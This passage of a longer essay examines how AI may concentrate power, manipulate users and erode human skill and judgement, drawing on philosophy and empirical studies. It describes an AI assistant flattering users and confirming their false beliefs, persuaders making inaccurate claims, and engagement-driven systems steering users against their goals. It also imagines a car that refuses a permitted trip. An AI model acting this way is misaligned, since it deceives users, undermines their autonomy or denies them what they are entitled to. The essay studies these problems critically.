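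Algocracy also makes it easier to concentrate power. Grey and Segerie observe that automating administration removes human discretion. If 5,000 officials each interpret a rule, a minister who wants to punish a particular town needs many of them to cooperate, but if a single system applies the rule, the minister may need only the person who can change its settings.

### Who is responsible if nobody intended it?

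Unlike a coup, a concentration of power that nobody plotted may have no obvious culprits. Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice helps with such cases. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy needs to live near her job but cannot afford to, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a suitable flat but cannot pay the three months' rent required as a deposit, and she and her children risk becoming homeless. The landlord, the estate agents and her employer have all acted lawfully, and most of them have treated her decently.

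Young argues that people share responsibility for such an injustice if their actions help sustain the processes that produce it. This responsibility is a duty to join with others in changing those processes, and it does not imply guilt. Each person's duty depends on how much power they have over the processes, how much they benefit from them, how strong an interest they have in changing them, and whether they belong to a group that can act together.

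Suppose a shop owner replaces her bookkeeper with an AI subscription, as thousands of others do, and the profits go to a few AI companies. On Young's account, the shop owner bears a little responsibility for the growing concentration of power. She could meet it by supporting a tax on those profits, for example, and does not have to keep a bookkeeper she cannot afford. The head of an AI company bears much more responsibility because he has more influence and gains more. The bookkeeper also has some, since she has a strong interest in change and may belong to a union. Young accepts that victims share responsibility, though this can seem harsh, because she thinks they often understand the injustice best.

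In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young is too lenient. She argues that people who have a duty to help change an unjust process, and do nothing for ten years, surely deserve some blame. Nussbaum seems right, especially where people have had clear warnings. A minister who says that any minister would have automated the benefits office may escape blame for the original decision, but not for ignoring a decade of reports about its effects.

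Young's account does not excuse ordinary wrongdoing. An executive who orders a secret loyalty and an engineer who knowingly builds it are both guilty in the usual sense. An engineer who suspects nothing but skips an audit to meet a deadline is a harder case, because the company's incentives may have contributed to her carelessness.

### Will competition keep power spread out?

If many companies can build good AI, no single one should be able to dominate, but economists and lawyers disagree about whether competition will last. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, as a single railway often can. This is because training a model is very expensive, but answering one more question with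 it is cheap. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, describes parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or dominated by a few firms.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that trailing developers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12.5 million in two years. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, and DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, though critics note that this figure leaves out the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib say that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind the best.

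They also doubt that popular companies will pull ahead by collecting more data from users, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers design. Leaders can also lose their position, as Google did when OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, though it had looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017.

Still, Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies at the frontier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let one company's software use another's model. The estimate may leave out businesses that run open models on their own computers, but it suggests that most customers do not switch just because a slightly older model is free.

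Competition among AI companies might benefit customers without protecting citizens from the companies' power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit because competition is fierce. Most of the gains go to the rest of society, and wealth inequality falls. Yet Goldstein and Salib describe these companies as immensely powerful. A company that runs a country's hospitals and courts can threaten to stop running them, however thin its profit margin. Goldstein and Salib also concede that the gains might go to a dominant firm elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer.

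Open models make it harder for anyone to have exclusive access, but a model's usefulness depends on how much computing power is available to run it. A citizens' group running ten copies of a model could not match a company running ten million copies of the same one. Being six months behind the leader would also matter much more if AI research sped up. A follower would have half the leader's capability if capability doubled every six months, but one sixty-fourth if it doubled every month.

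Spreading AI widely also carries risks, because criminals and terrorists can use open models. Hadshar grants that concentrating AI in one place could reduce this danger and relieve the competitive pressure to neglect safety. But she argues that there are other ways to manage those risks, and that a struggle to become the one project in charge could make everyone more reckless.

### Can states regulate it?

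States could tax AI profits, break up companies or require them to share their models. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to hope that democratic institutions could keep such power in check. It argues that free elections have always been compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that the American constitution protected private property against popular control from the beginning.

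Even very powerful companies can lose their power. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, and both were among the most powerful companies of their time. People who hold power now, including voters, journalists and rival businesses, also have good reason to resist newcomers who might take that power. But these groups need to know what is happening and have time to respond. The lawsuit that led to AT&T's break-up lasted about eight years, and an AI company could develop many generations of models in that time.

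Regulation can also give power to people who might abuse it. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official to do so. If a government merged every AI company into one national project, fewer people would be in a position to seize power, but whoever controlled the project would have the combined resources of all the companies.

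The risk of abuse therefore depends on the details of the powers. A regulator that can stop a company from releasing a model has much less power to abuse than a ministry that runs the country's only advanced model. For military AI, parliament and the courts could each have the power to halt a system, while several officials would have to agree to use it. The president in the earlier case would then have needed other officials to agree before he could use the robots to close parliament.

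## Can AI steer people's choices without their noticing?

A government or company that could change what people want would have less need to threaten them. Voters, journalists and workers can resist concentrated power only while they can make up their own minds. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI chatbots every week, and the danger is that AI could make their beliefs and wishes less authentic. That danger could come from a propagandist or from an ordinary product that earns more when its users behave in a certain way.

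### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a gym wants Leila to renew her membership. It can persuade her by pointing out how often she comes, or by offering a discount, and she can consider either and still say no. It can coerce her by threatening a lawsuit that she can't afford to fight. She has no acceptable alternative, though she understands what is happening. Or the gym's app can detect that she weighs herself when she is unhappy, and send the renewal offer just after she steps off the scales. She is free to refuse, but the gym has interfered with the way she decides.

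Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The gym's message fits this definition as long as Leila doesn't realise why it arrived when it did. She may waste money, but Susser and colleagues think the harm to her autonomy is more fundamental. Her autonomy could be harmed even if she got fitter, because the gym would still have exploited her low mood to influence her decision.

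### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not always hidden. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees that he is trying to make her feel guilty, but it works anyway and she cancels. In another of his examples, Zaire, who works in online marketing, notices more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, yet she starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

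Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that Janice knows what her father is doing and can weigh it as she would any other consideration. If she gives in, she has acted on a poor reason, as people often do. This reply is less convincing for Zaire, because the advertisements work on her despite her efforts to discount them.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim. On that view, if a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, even though he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. Governments that accept the view might conclude that they should teach the public to spot tricks and leave alone the companies that use them.

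On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. The gym chose its moment because the timing worked, and would have done so whether or not the timing helped Leila see a reason to exercise. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents often get small children into their coats without appealing to reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

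The choice between the accounts matters for regulation. A notice explaining how an app times its offers would make the influence less hidden but no less careless. However, Klenk's definition covers much ordinary advertising, so it has to be combined with an argument about which careless influence is wrong.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

A video recommender has no obvious intentions. Its engineers do, and one could say that they use the software to manipulate viewers. But they may not know what the system has learned. It could learn that lonely people watch longest when shown gloomy videos after midnight, without anyone at the company having thought of this.

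Klenk allows that technologies might themselves be manipulators, but his definition of manipulation requires an aim. Whether a recommender has one depends on how strictly we define "aim". The other half of the definition is easier to meet, because a recommender rewarded for viewing time is rewarded whether or not a video gives anyone a good reason to watch it.

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, avoids the problem by describing only how a system behaves. He calls a system adversarial to a person if it acts as if it were maximising some measure whose value depends on that person acting against their own higher-order goals, which are goals people choose on reflection, such as staying healthy. For the viewer's autonomy, asking how a system behaves seems more useful than asking what it intends, since losing sleep is just as bad for the viewer if the system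 has no intentions. Intentions matter more for deciding whom to blame, and a company that measures only viewing time can hardly use its ignorance of other effects as an excuse.

### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders suggest that AI has an advantage because it can say a great deal very quickly. This is a simpler advantage than the one people often fear, which is that AI will tailor messages to their personalities.

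*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

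| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

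The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held its speed and length to roughly the debaters' level. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With those limits in place, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was, though this doesn't show why more claims persuade.

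In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The team had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. A single conversation may therefore matter little unless it comes just before a vote. Daily conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this. The experiments also relied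 on paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of most voters' attention.

It is less clear that the AI manipulated anyone. The researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, which sounds like ordinary argument. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying. On Klenk's account, a persuader that chooses claims for their effect, regardless of whether they are true, would be manipulative even if it argued openly for its position.

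### Flattery in real conversations

Many companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Since people tend to like answers that agree with them, this can produce sycophancy, in which an assistant flatters users or confirms what they already believe. If a user asks whether her colleagues are plotting against her, the assistant may sympathetically tell her that they are.

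In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone who loves a local forest might believe an AI's false claim that it is scrubland, absorb the view that jobs matter more, or send the council an AI-written letter that misstates her position.

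Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. Among severe cases, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that harm had happened. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their values. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

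Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were above average even where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted against their values, often with regret. This makes sense, because people who hold a false belief do not know they are mistaken.

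One experiment suggests that training on approval may not make all this steadily worse. Researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and used a model trained to predict human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This selection did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or increase it much.

The rates are rough estimates. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings came within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, which is a fairly lenient test of accuracy. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. Even low rates can affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about 76,000 of them.

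### Systems rewarded for attention

Suppose Omar means to go to bed at eleven. One video would satisfy him in ten minutes, while another would lead him to watch four more and keep him up until midnight. A recommender that is rewarded for viewing time will learn to offer the second kind, even though it has no representation of his bedtime. In Crook's terms, the recommender is adversarial to Omar but not to his retired neighbour, who has been looking forward to an evening of films.

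Crook argues that such systems are harder to resist because people misjudge what they are dealing with. He describes a system by its agential profile, the degree to which it has each of eight properties associated with agency. People recognise an agent mainly by its body, its ability to move by itself, its pursuit of goals and its persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog notices all of these and slows down. But an agent is also harder to deal with when it learns fast, behaves flexibly and has parts that work well together. A recommender has plenty of these properties, but it has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app, so Omar is less careful with it than the runner is with the dog.

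This explains the harm only if four conditions hold: Omar suffers from acting against his own goals, the system behaves adversarially, its agent-like abilities contribute to the harm, and he suffers more because he did not recognise it as an agent. To support the third condition, Crook cites research linking recommenders to excessive viewing. He concedes that the evidence for the fourth is only suggestive. It comes from studies in which people responded differently to the same technology depending on how the researchers described it.

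There is also some evidence against the fourth condition. Zaire is a fictional example, but she recognised the targeting and it still worked on her. More importantly, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Crook could answer that such labels identify the author without warning people that the system's goal conflicts with theirs. A notice telling Omar that the app benefits when he stays up might protect him better.

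People can make the opposite mistake with chatbots and credit them with too much agency. Some of the Claude users in Anthropic's study called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Crook accepts that people make both mistakes and suggests clear cues that a system is partly an agent, but the two mistakes seem to need different remedies. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends making chatbots sound less human, and cites an experiment with 385 adults in which a machine-like style made people feel more distant from the system. Such a style might help someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, but it could make a recommender seem even more harmless than it already does.

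### Wanting what the system makes easy

People's wishes can also change without anyone trying to change them. The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and philosophers call this adaptive preference formation. In *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, Prunkl (2024) identifies it as a challenge from AI that has received much less attention than manipulation.

Suppose a medical practice offers patients a consultation with an AI within a minute or with a doctor in three weeks. At first, most want the doctor but settle for the AI because they can't wait. A year later, many say they prefer the AI. They may have learned that it is good, or they may have stopped wanting something that was hard to get. If the practice offered them a doctor the next day, those who had only been avoiding the wait would accept. But the practice could not use this offer to distinguish patients who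 had learned that the AI was good from those who had stopped wanting a doctor, since both might decline.

Neither Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation nor Klenk's covers this case, because it can happen without anyone exploiting the patients or trying to change what they want. The effect can still reinforce itself. As demand for doctors falls, the practice employs fewer of them, the wait grows to five weeks, and more patients decide that they never much liked seeing a doctor.

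Adapting is not always a loss. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has responded sensibly to a limit that nobody could remove. The patients' case is more troubling because the practice could have hired another doctor, and the patients' new preferences make it less likely that anyone will ask it to.

### A changed preference that someone endorses

Suppose Nina sings in a choir on Thursdays and starts using an AI companion whose maker rewards it for minutes of conversation. The system learns that she talks longest after a bad day. On Thursdays it asks about her work just before she is due to leave for rehearsal. When she mentions that the conductor corrected her, it tells her she deserves better. Eighteen months later she has left the choir. She says she never enjoyed it much, prefers her evenings with the companion and is glad she changed.

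Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires might suggest that Nina has lost no autonomy, because she approves of her new preference. But the conversations that changed her preference may also have produced her approval of it. The people in Anthropic's study who adopted distorted beliefs mostly kept believing them, so contentment is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Nina's case is also harder to check, because no fact would show that she is wrong to prefer quiet evenings.

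The philosopher John Christman has proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process by which her desire developed if she had attended to it. Suppose Nina reads a record of what the system did and why. If she is furious and goes back to the choir, her preference for leaving was never fully hers. If she says that she had been bored for years and would have left anyway, it is hard to insist that the preference isn't hers, although the company still manipulated her. A company can therefore wrong someone by the way it influences her, even if she would not disown the resulting preference.

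The case is difficult if she reads the record and doesn't care because months of flattery have left her unable to take any criticism of the companion seriously. Her answer then depends on the judgement that the flattery may have damaged. A month without the companion and a few rehearsals would give better evidence than asking her again, but not proof.

This test does not require a preference free of influence, so it can allow that everyone's preferences have a history they did not choose, and that Nina's parents may have pushed her into singing. A friend who told Nina openly that the choir seemed to make her miserable would also have influenced her, but she could have weighed what the friend said. Nina seems to have lost some autonomy while the system was steering her without her knowledge. She would regain it if she came to understand what had happened, could seriously consider going back,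 and still preferred to stay at home.

### Can AI help people think for themselves?

AI can correct people's mistakes with the same abilities that let it mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others which found that AI can effectively talk people into such beliefs. A system's effect on people's beliefs therefore depends greatly on what its deployers ask it to do.

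AI persuasion might leave voters better informed if it were more accurate than the campaigning it replaced. Because it costs little, it could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Because listeners were so poor at noticing false claims, accuracy would depend mostly on the companies that build and run the systems. Those companies could also decide which positions their models will argue for.

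Assistants can help people reflect as well as give them facts. When a user asks whether her boyfriend is "toxic", an assistant could ask what he did, mention other ways of seeing it and help her work out what she wants from the relationship. Sharma and colleagues say this kind of answer poses no threat to her value judgements. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first. A woman whose partner has just hit her, for example, first needs help getting somewhere safe.

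Commercial pressure may discourage companies from building assistants that prompt users to reflect, since users tended to approve of the conversations that put their judgement at risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this approval might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and not just a passing taste for flattery. If a company trained its assistant to ask more questions, some customers might switch to one that told them what to do.

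## Does relying on AI weaken skill and judgement?

Even an honest AI assistant that never flatters anyone could leave people worse at making decisions by making so many for them. Choosing well seems to be partly a skill, and people keep up most skills by using them. If this is true of judgement, people who hand their decisions to AI might gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves.

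### Judgement as a skill

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes an everyday version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*. People constantly judge whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and algorithms now make many of these decisions. Eisikovits expects people to get worse at such judgements as they make fewer of them. His worry does not depend on AI becoming very powerful, since he wrote when AI could do far less than it can now and thought it was nowhere near able to cause a catastrophe.

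Shannon Vallor, another philosopher, has argued since 2015 that moral skills could fade in the same way. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor compares it to how machinists and artisans lost their skills when machines took over their work. Her examples include automated weapons and robots that look after people. A son who cares for his elderly father has to notice when his father wants help with his buttons and when he would rather struggle alone. If a robot does the caring, the son gets less practice at noticing. Vallor also thinks technology could improve people's moral skills, but doubts that market forces favour this.

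She has since compared AI to a mirror, because a system trained on records of past human conduct reflects that conduct. A system trained only on English writing from 1850 would probably have produced advice that a husband should control his wife's property. The people who later changed the law that gave husbands this control had to see something wrong in what most of their contemporaries accepted. Some writers in 1850 already opposed the law, and the system could have repeated their arguments too, but somebody would still have had to judge which arguments were right.

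### Losing the skill, the confidence or the occasion

Suppose Ruth has assessed business loans at a bank for 20 years, and the bank buys an AI system to do the same job. If the bank took away her authority to approve loans, she would lose the chance to decide, though she could still judge an application as well as ever. If she kept her authority, she might see how often the system is right, lose confidence in her own judgement, and approve whatever it recommends. After ten years of this, she might lose the skill itself and no longer be able to tell a sound business from a weak one.

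These losses need different remedies. The bank could restore Ruth's authority overnight, but she would need some successes of her own to regain confidence, and perhaps years of practice to regain the skill. One loss can also lead to another, since a person who rarely decides loses skill, makes mistakes when she does decide, and becomes more willing to defer. *Brainrot* (2026) draws a similar distinction between losing agency over one's skills and losing the ability to perform without AI. It also includes the loss of the meaning people find in mastering something.

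### Krook's tipping point

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that humanity as a whole could lose its capacity to decide. AI would become better than people at more and more decisions, until it no longer made sense to rely on human judgement. After that, people who insisted on deciding for themselves would get worse results, and institutions would also start to favour the AI's decisions. Human skills would then waste away from disuse. Krook assumes that the AI would always act in people's best interests.

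Driving may be approaching such a point. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines a very cautious car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

Krook compares humanity's position after the tipping point to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run someone's life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her finances and much of her daily life while she kept performing around the world. Her case mainly shows that a person can lose the chance to make their own choices and still keep a great deal of skill, so it gives little support to the claim that the skills themselves would waste away.

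Krook also considers each decision separately when claiming that human decisions would become illogical. Suppose an AI system decides correctly 90% of the time, while a person is right 80% of the time if she keeps in practice and 60% if she does not. If she can keep in practice by making one decision in ten herself, average accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. This loss brings no benefit if the AI always works, but if the AI is unavailable for a tenth of all decisions, she will be right about 88% of the time overall if she has kept in practice and 87% if she has not. It can therefore be rational to accept slightly worse decisions now to stay capable. This reason weakens as AI becomes more dependable, so the tipping point could still arrive, though later than Krook's argument suggests.

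### Did the endoscopists lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

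Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer growths, although more of these patients were men, who tend to have more growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

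If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost concentration more than skill. The clinics switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations unaided. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months, while still practising, what they had spent decades learning. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance was probably part of the explanation. A missed growth is equally dangerous either way, but concentration should be easier to recover than skill. The researchers did not follow the doctors long enough to find out whether they recovered.

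### Students who never learn the skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some had no AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, so they might not have noticed a problem.

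This experiment is better evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study, but it tested a skill the students were still learning. In a review of such research, *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a basic skill. The experiment did not examine whether students who did badly on one test caught up the following term.

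### The experiments of 2026

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants worked through problems, some of them with help from GPT-5, which already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

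| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the AI may have helped weaker participants pass the screening. Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone before anyone could use the AI, and the difference in skipping was then small enough that it could have been due to chance.

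The AI users had missed some practice, though a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions. Some had apparently also lost the will to keep trying, perhaps because instant answers made unaided work feel slow. They lost no money by giving up, since their pay did not depend on their answers. In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so they cannot say whether the effect lasted even an hour.

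Riva and colleagues describe several other experiments, with mixed results. In one, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, and those with AI scored about 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, while those without it scored 67%. In another, undergraduates who had used ordinary AI tools to study a new topic did better on unaided tests and were still ahead a week later. The longest experiment followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. While the lawyers were using AI, it improved the junior lawyers' drafts the most. On a later task without AI, however, the senior lawyers benefited most, perhaps because they knew enough to learn from what the AI had written.

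Much of the research on critical thinking relies on surveys. Riva and colleagues, for example, cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically. AI may have made them less critical, or less critical people may have trusted AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that such surveys do not establish that skills have declined. It also describes controlled experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), AI can support critical thinking when students use it reflectively and with guidance, but tends to replace it otherwise.

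None of these studies shows the lasting loss of an established skill. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign skilled people to work with or without AI, perhaps for years, then test them all unaided, and test them again after some practice. People who recovered within weeks had probably just been rusty. The studies also did not measure moral judgement, so the evidence for Vallor's claim is indirect.

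### Why expertise might not come back

A society can lose a skill permanently even if each person could have relearned it. Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who can read scans. Each works for 30 years, and their retirements are spread evenly over time. AI takes over the work, and the hospitals stop training new doctors to do it. After 27 years, only 100 of the doctors are left, and they will all retire within three years. If the hospitals restart training at that point and it takes ten years, none of the 100 will still be working when the first trainees qualify.

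The country could ask retired doctors to teach, or hire experts from abroad if other countries had kept any. AI might teach people too. Riva and colleagues cite a trial with 194 physics students, who learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a good class. But if no human expert remained, nobody could easily tell whether the tutor was teaching the right things.

The same problem affects supervision. People can sometimes check work they could not do themselves, as a passenger who can't drive a train can tell whether it has reached the right city. But a hospital manager who can't read scans may not learn of a missed tumour until years later. Supervisors also get less practice as AI improves, but must still handle the cases that are hardest for the AI. Riva and colleagues think the abilities needed to supervise, correct or replace AI may be among the first to decline.

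In a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu and others, accurate advice from AI leads people to put less effort into learning, until a society's shared general knowledge begins to erode. Nobody has yet observed this.

### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

People have had similar fears about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was partly right, since few people now memorise long poems. But writing also gave people a new way to exercise judgement, by letting them set out long arguments and find the mistakes in them. This is why Eisikovits worries that ChatGPT will put an end to writing assignments, which teachers use to teach critical thinking.

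Calculators took over a narrower task than AI does, and schools kept teaching arithmetic. Liu and colleagues argue that children still need to master fractions because they cannot learn algebra without them. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that people can design such tools either to build a skill or to replace it.

Satellite navigation is the closest comparison, because a driver who follows spoken directions can reach her destination without learning the route. This loss does most drivers little harm, because the system nearly always works, they soon notice if it has taken them to the wrong place, and they still decide where to go. By contrast, an AI system that advised someone to leave her husband would be helping to decide what she should do, and she might never find out whether the advice had been wrong.

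### Do people gain higher-level skills instead?

Many people reply that when machines take over routine work, people move on to something more demanding. An architect who no longer draws every plan by hand can compare twenty designs in the time one used to take. The survey of 319 knowledge workers offers some support for this reply. Krook reports that those who used AI spent less effort producing work and more effort checking information, combining the AI's answers and overseeing the task.

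In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor accepts that past automation eventually created new and richer kinds of human expertise, but she doubts that this will continue. Machine expertise, or the appearance of it, may increasingly seem a cheap and convenient substitute for human wisdom. If AI could also do the checking and overseeing, people might have no higher-level work to move into.

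Higher-level skills also often depend on lower-level ones. *Brainrot* cites research in which people who had AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Programmers need all three skills to check what an AI has written.

Judgement is harder to hand over to AI than arithmetic. People who add up the same numbers correctly get the same total, but two sensible daughters might disagree about whether to move their mother into a nursing home, because one cares more about her safety and the other about her wish to stay at home. An AI system could predict how often their mother would fall, but the decision also depends on what the family values. If the daughters simply did what the system recommended, the choice would be less their own.

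People also use judgement to decide which machines to trust, and for what. Someone who cannot add can safely rely on a calculator, but someone with very poor judgement could not tell when to rely on an AI adviser. People who handed over all of their judgement would therefore have no way to notice that this had been a mistake.

However, judgement may be many separate skills. If Ruth stops assessing loans, she may still be just as good at settling her children's quarrels. Delegating some decisions can also leave more time for others. A head teacher who lets AI draw up the timetable could spend the afternoon with a pupil who has been bullying his classmates, and she would get more moral practice than before. She would get less if she also asked the AI what to do about the pupil.

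Riva and colleagues suggest that people who are still learning a skill should attempt a task themselves before they consult AI, and that organisations should regularly measure what their staff can do without it. This would take time, and it would make little sense for every skill. They propose choosing which skills to preserve by how important each one is and how serious its absence would be if the AI failed. By that standard, a hospital could let its staff forget how to draw up a rota by hand, but it would need to keep doctors who could tell when the AI had misread a scan.

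## Would life under capable and well-meaning AI be worse for people?

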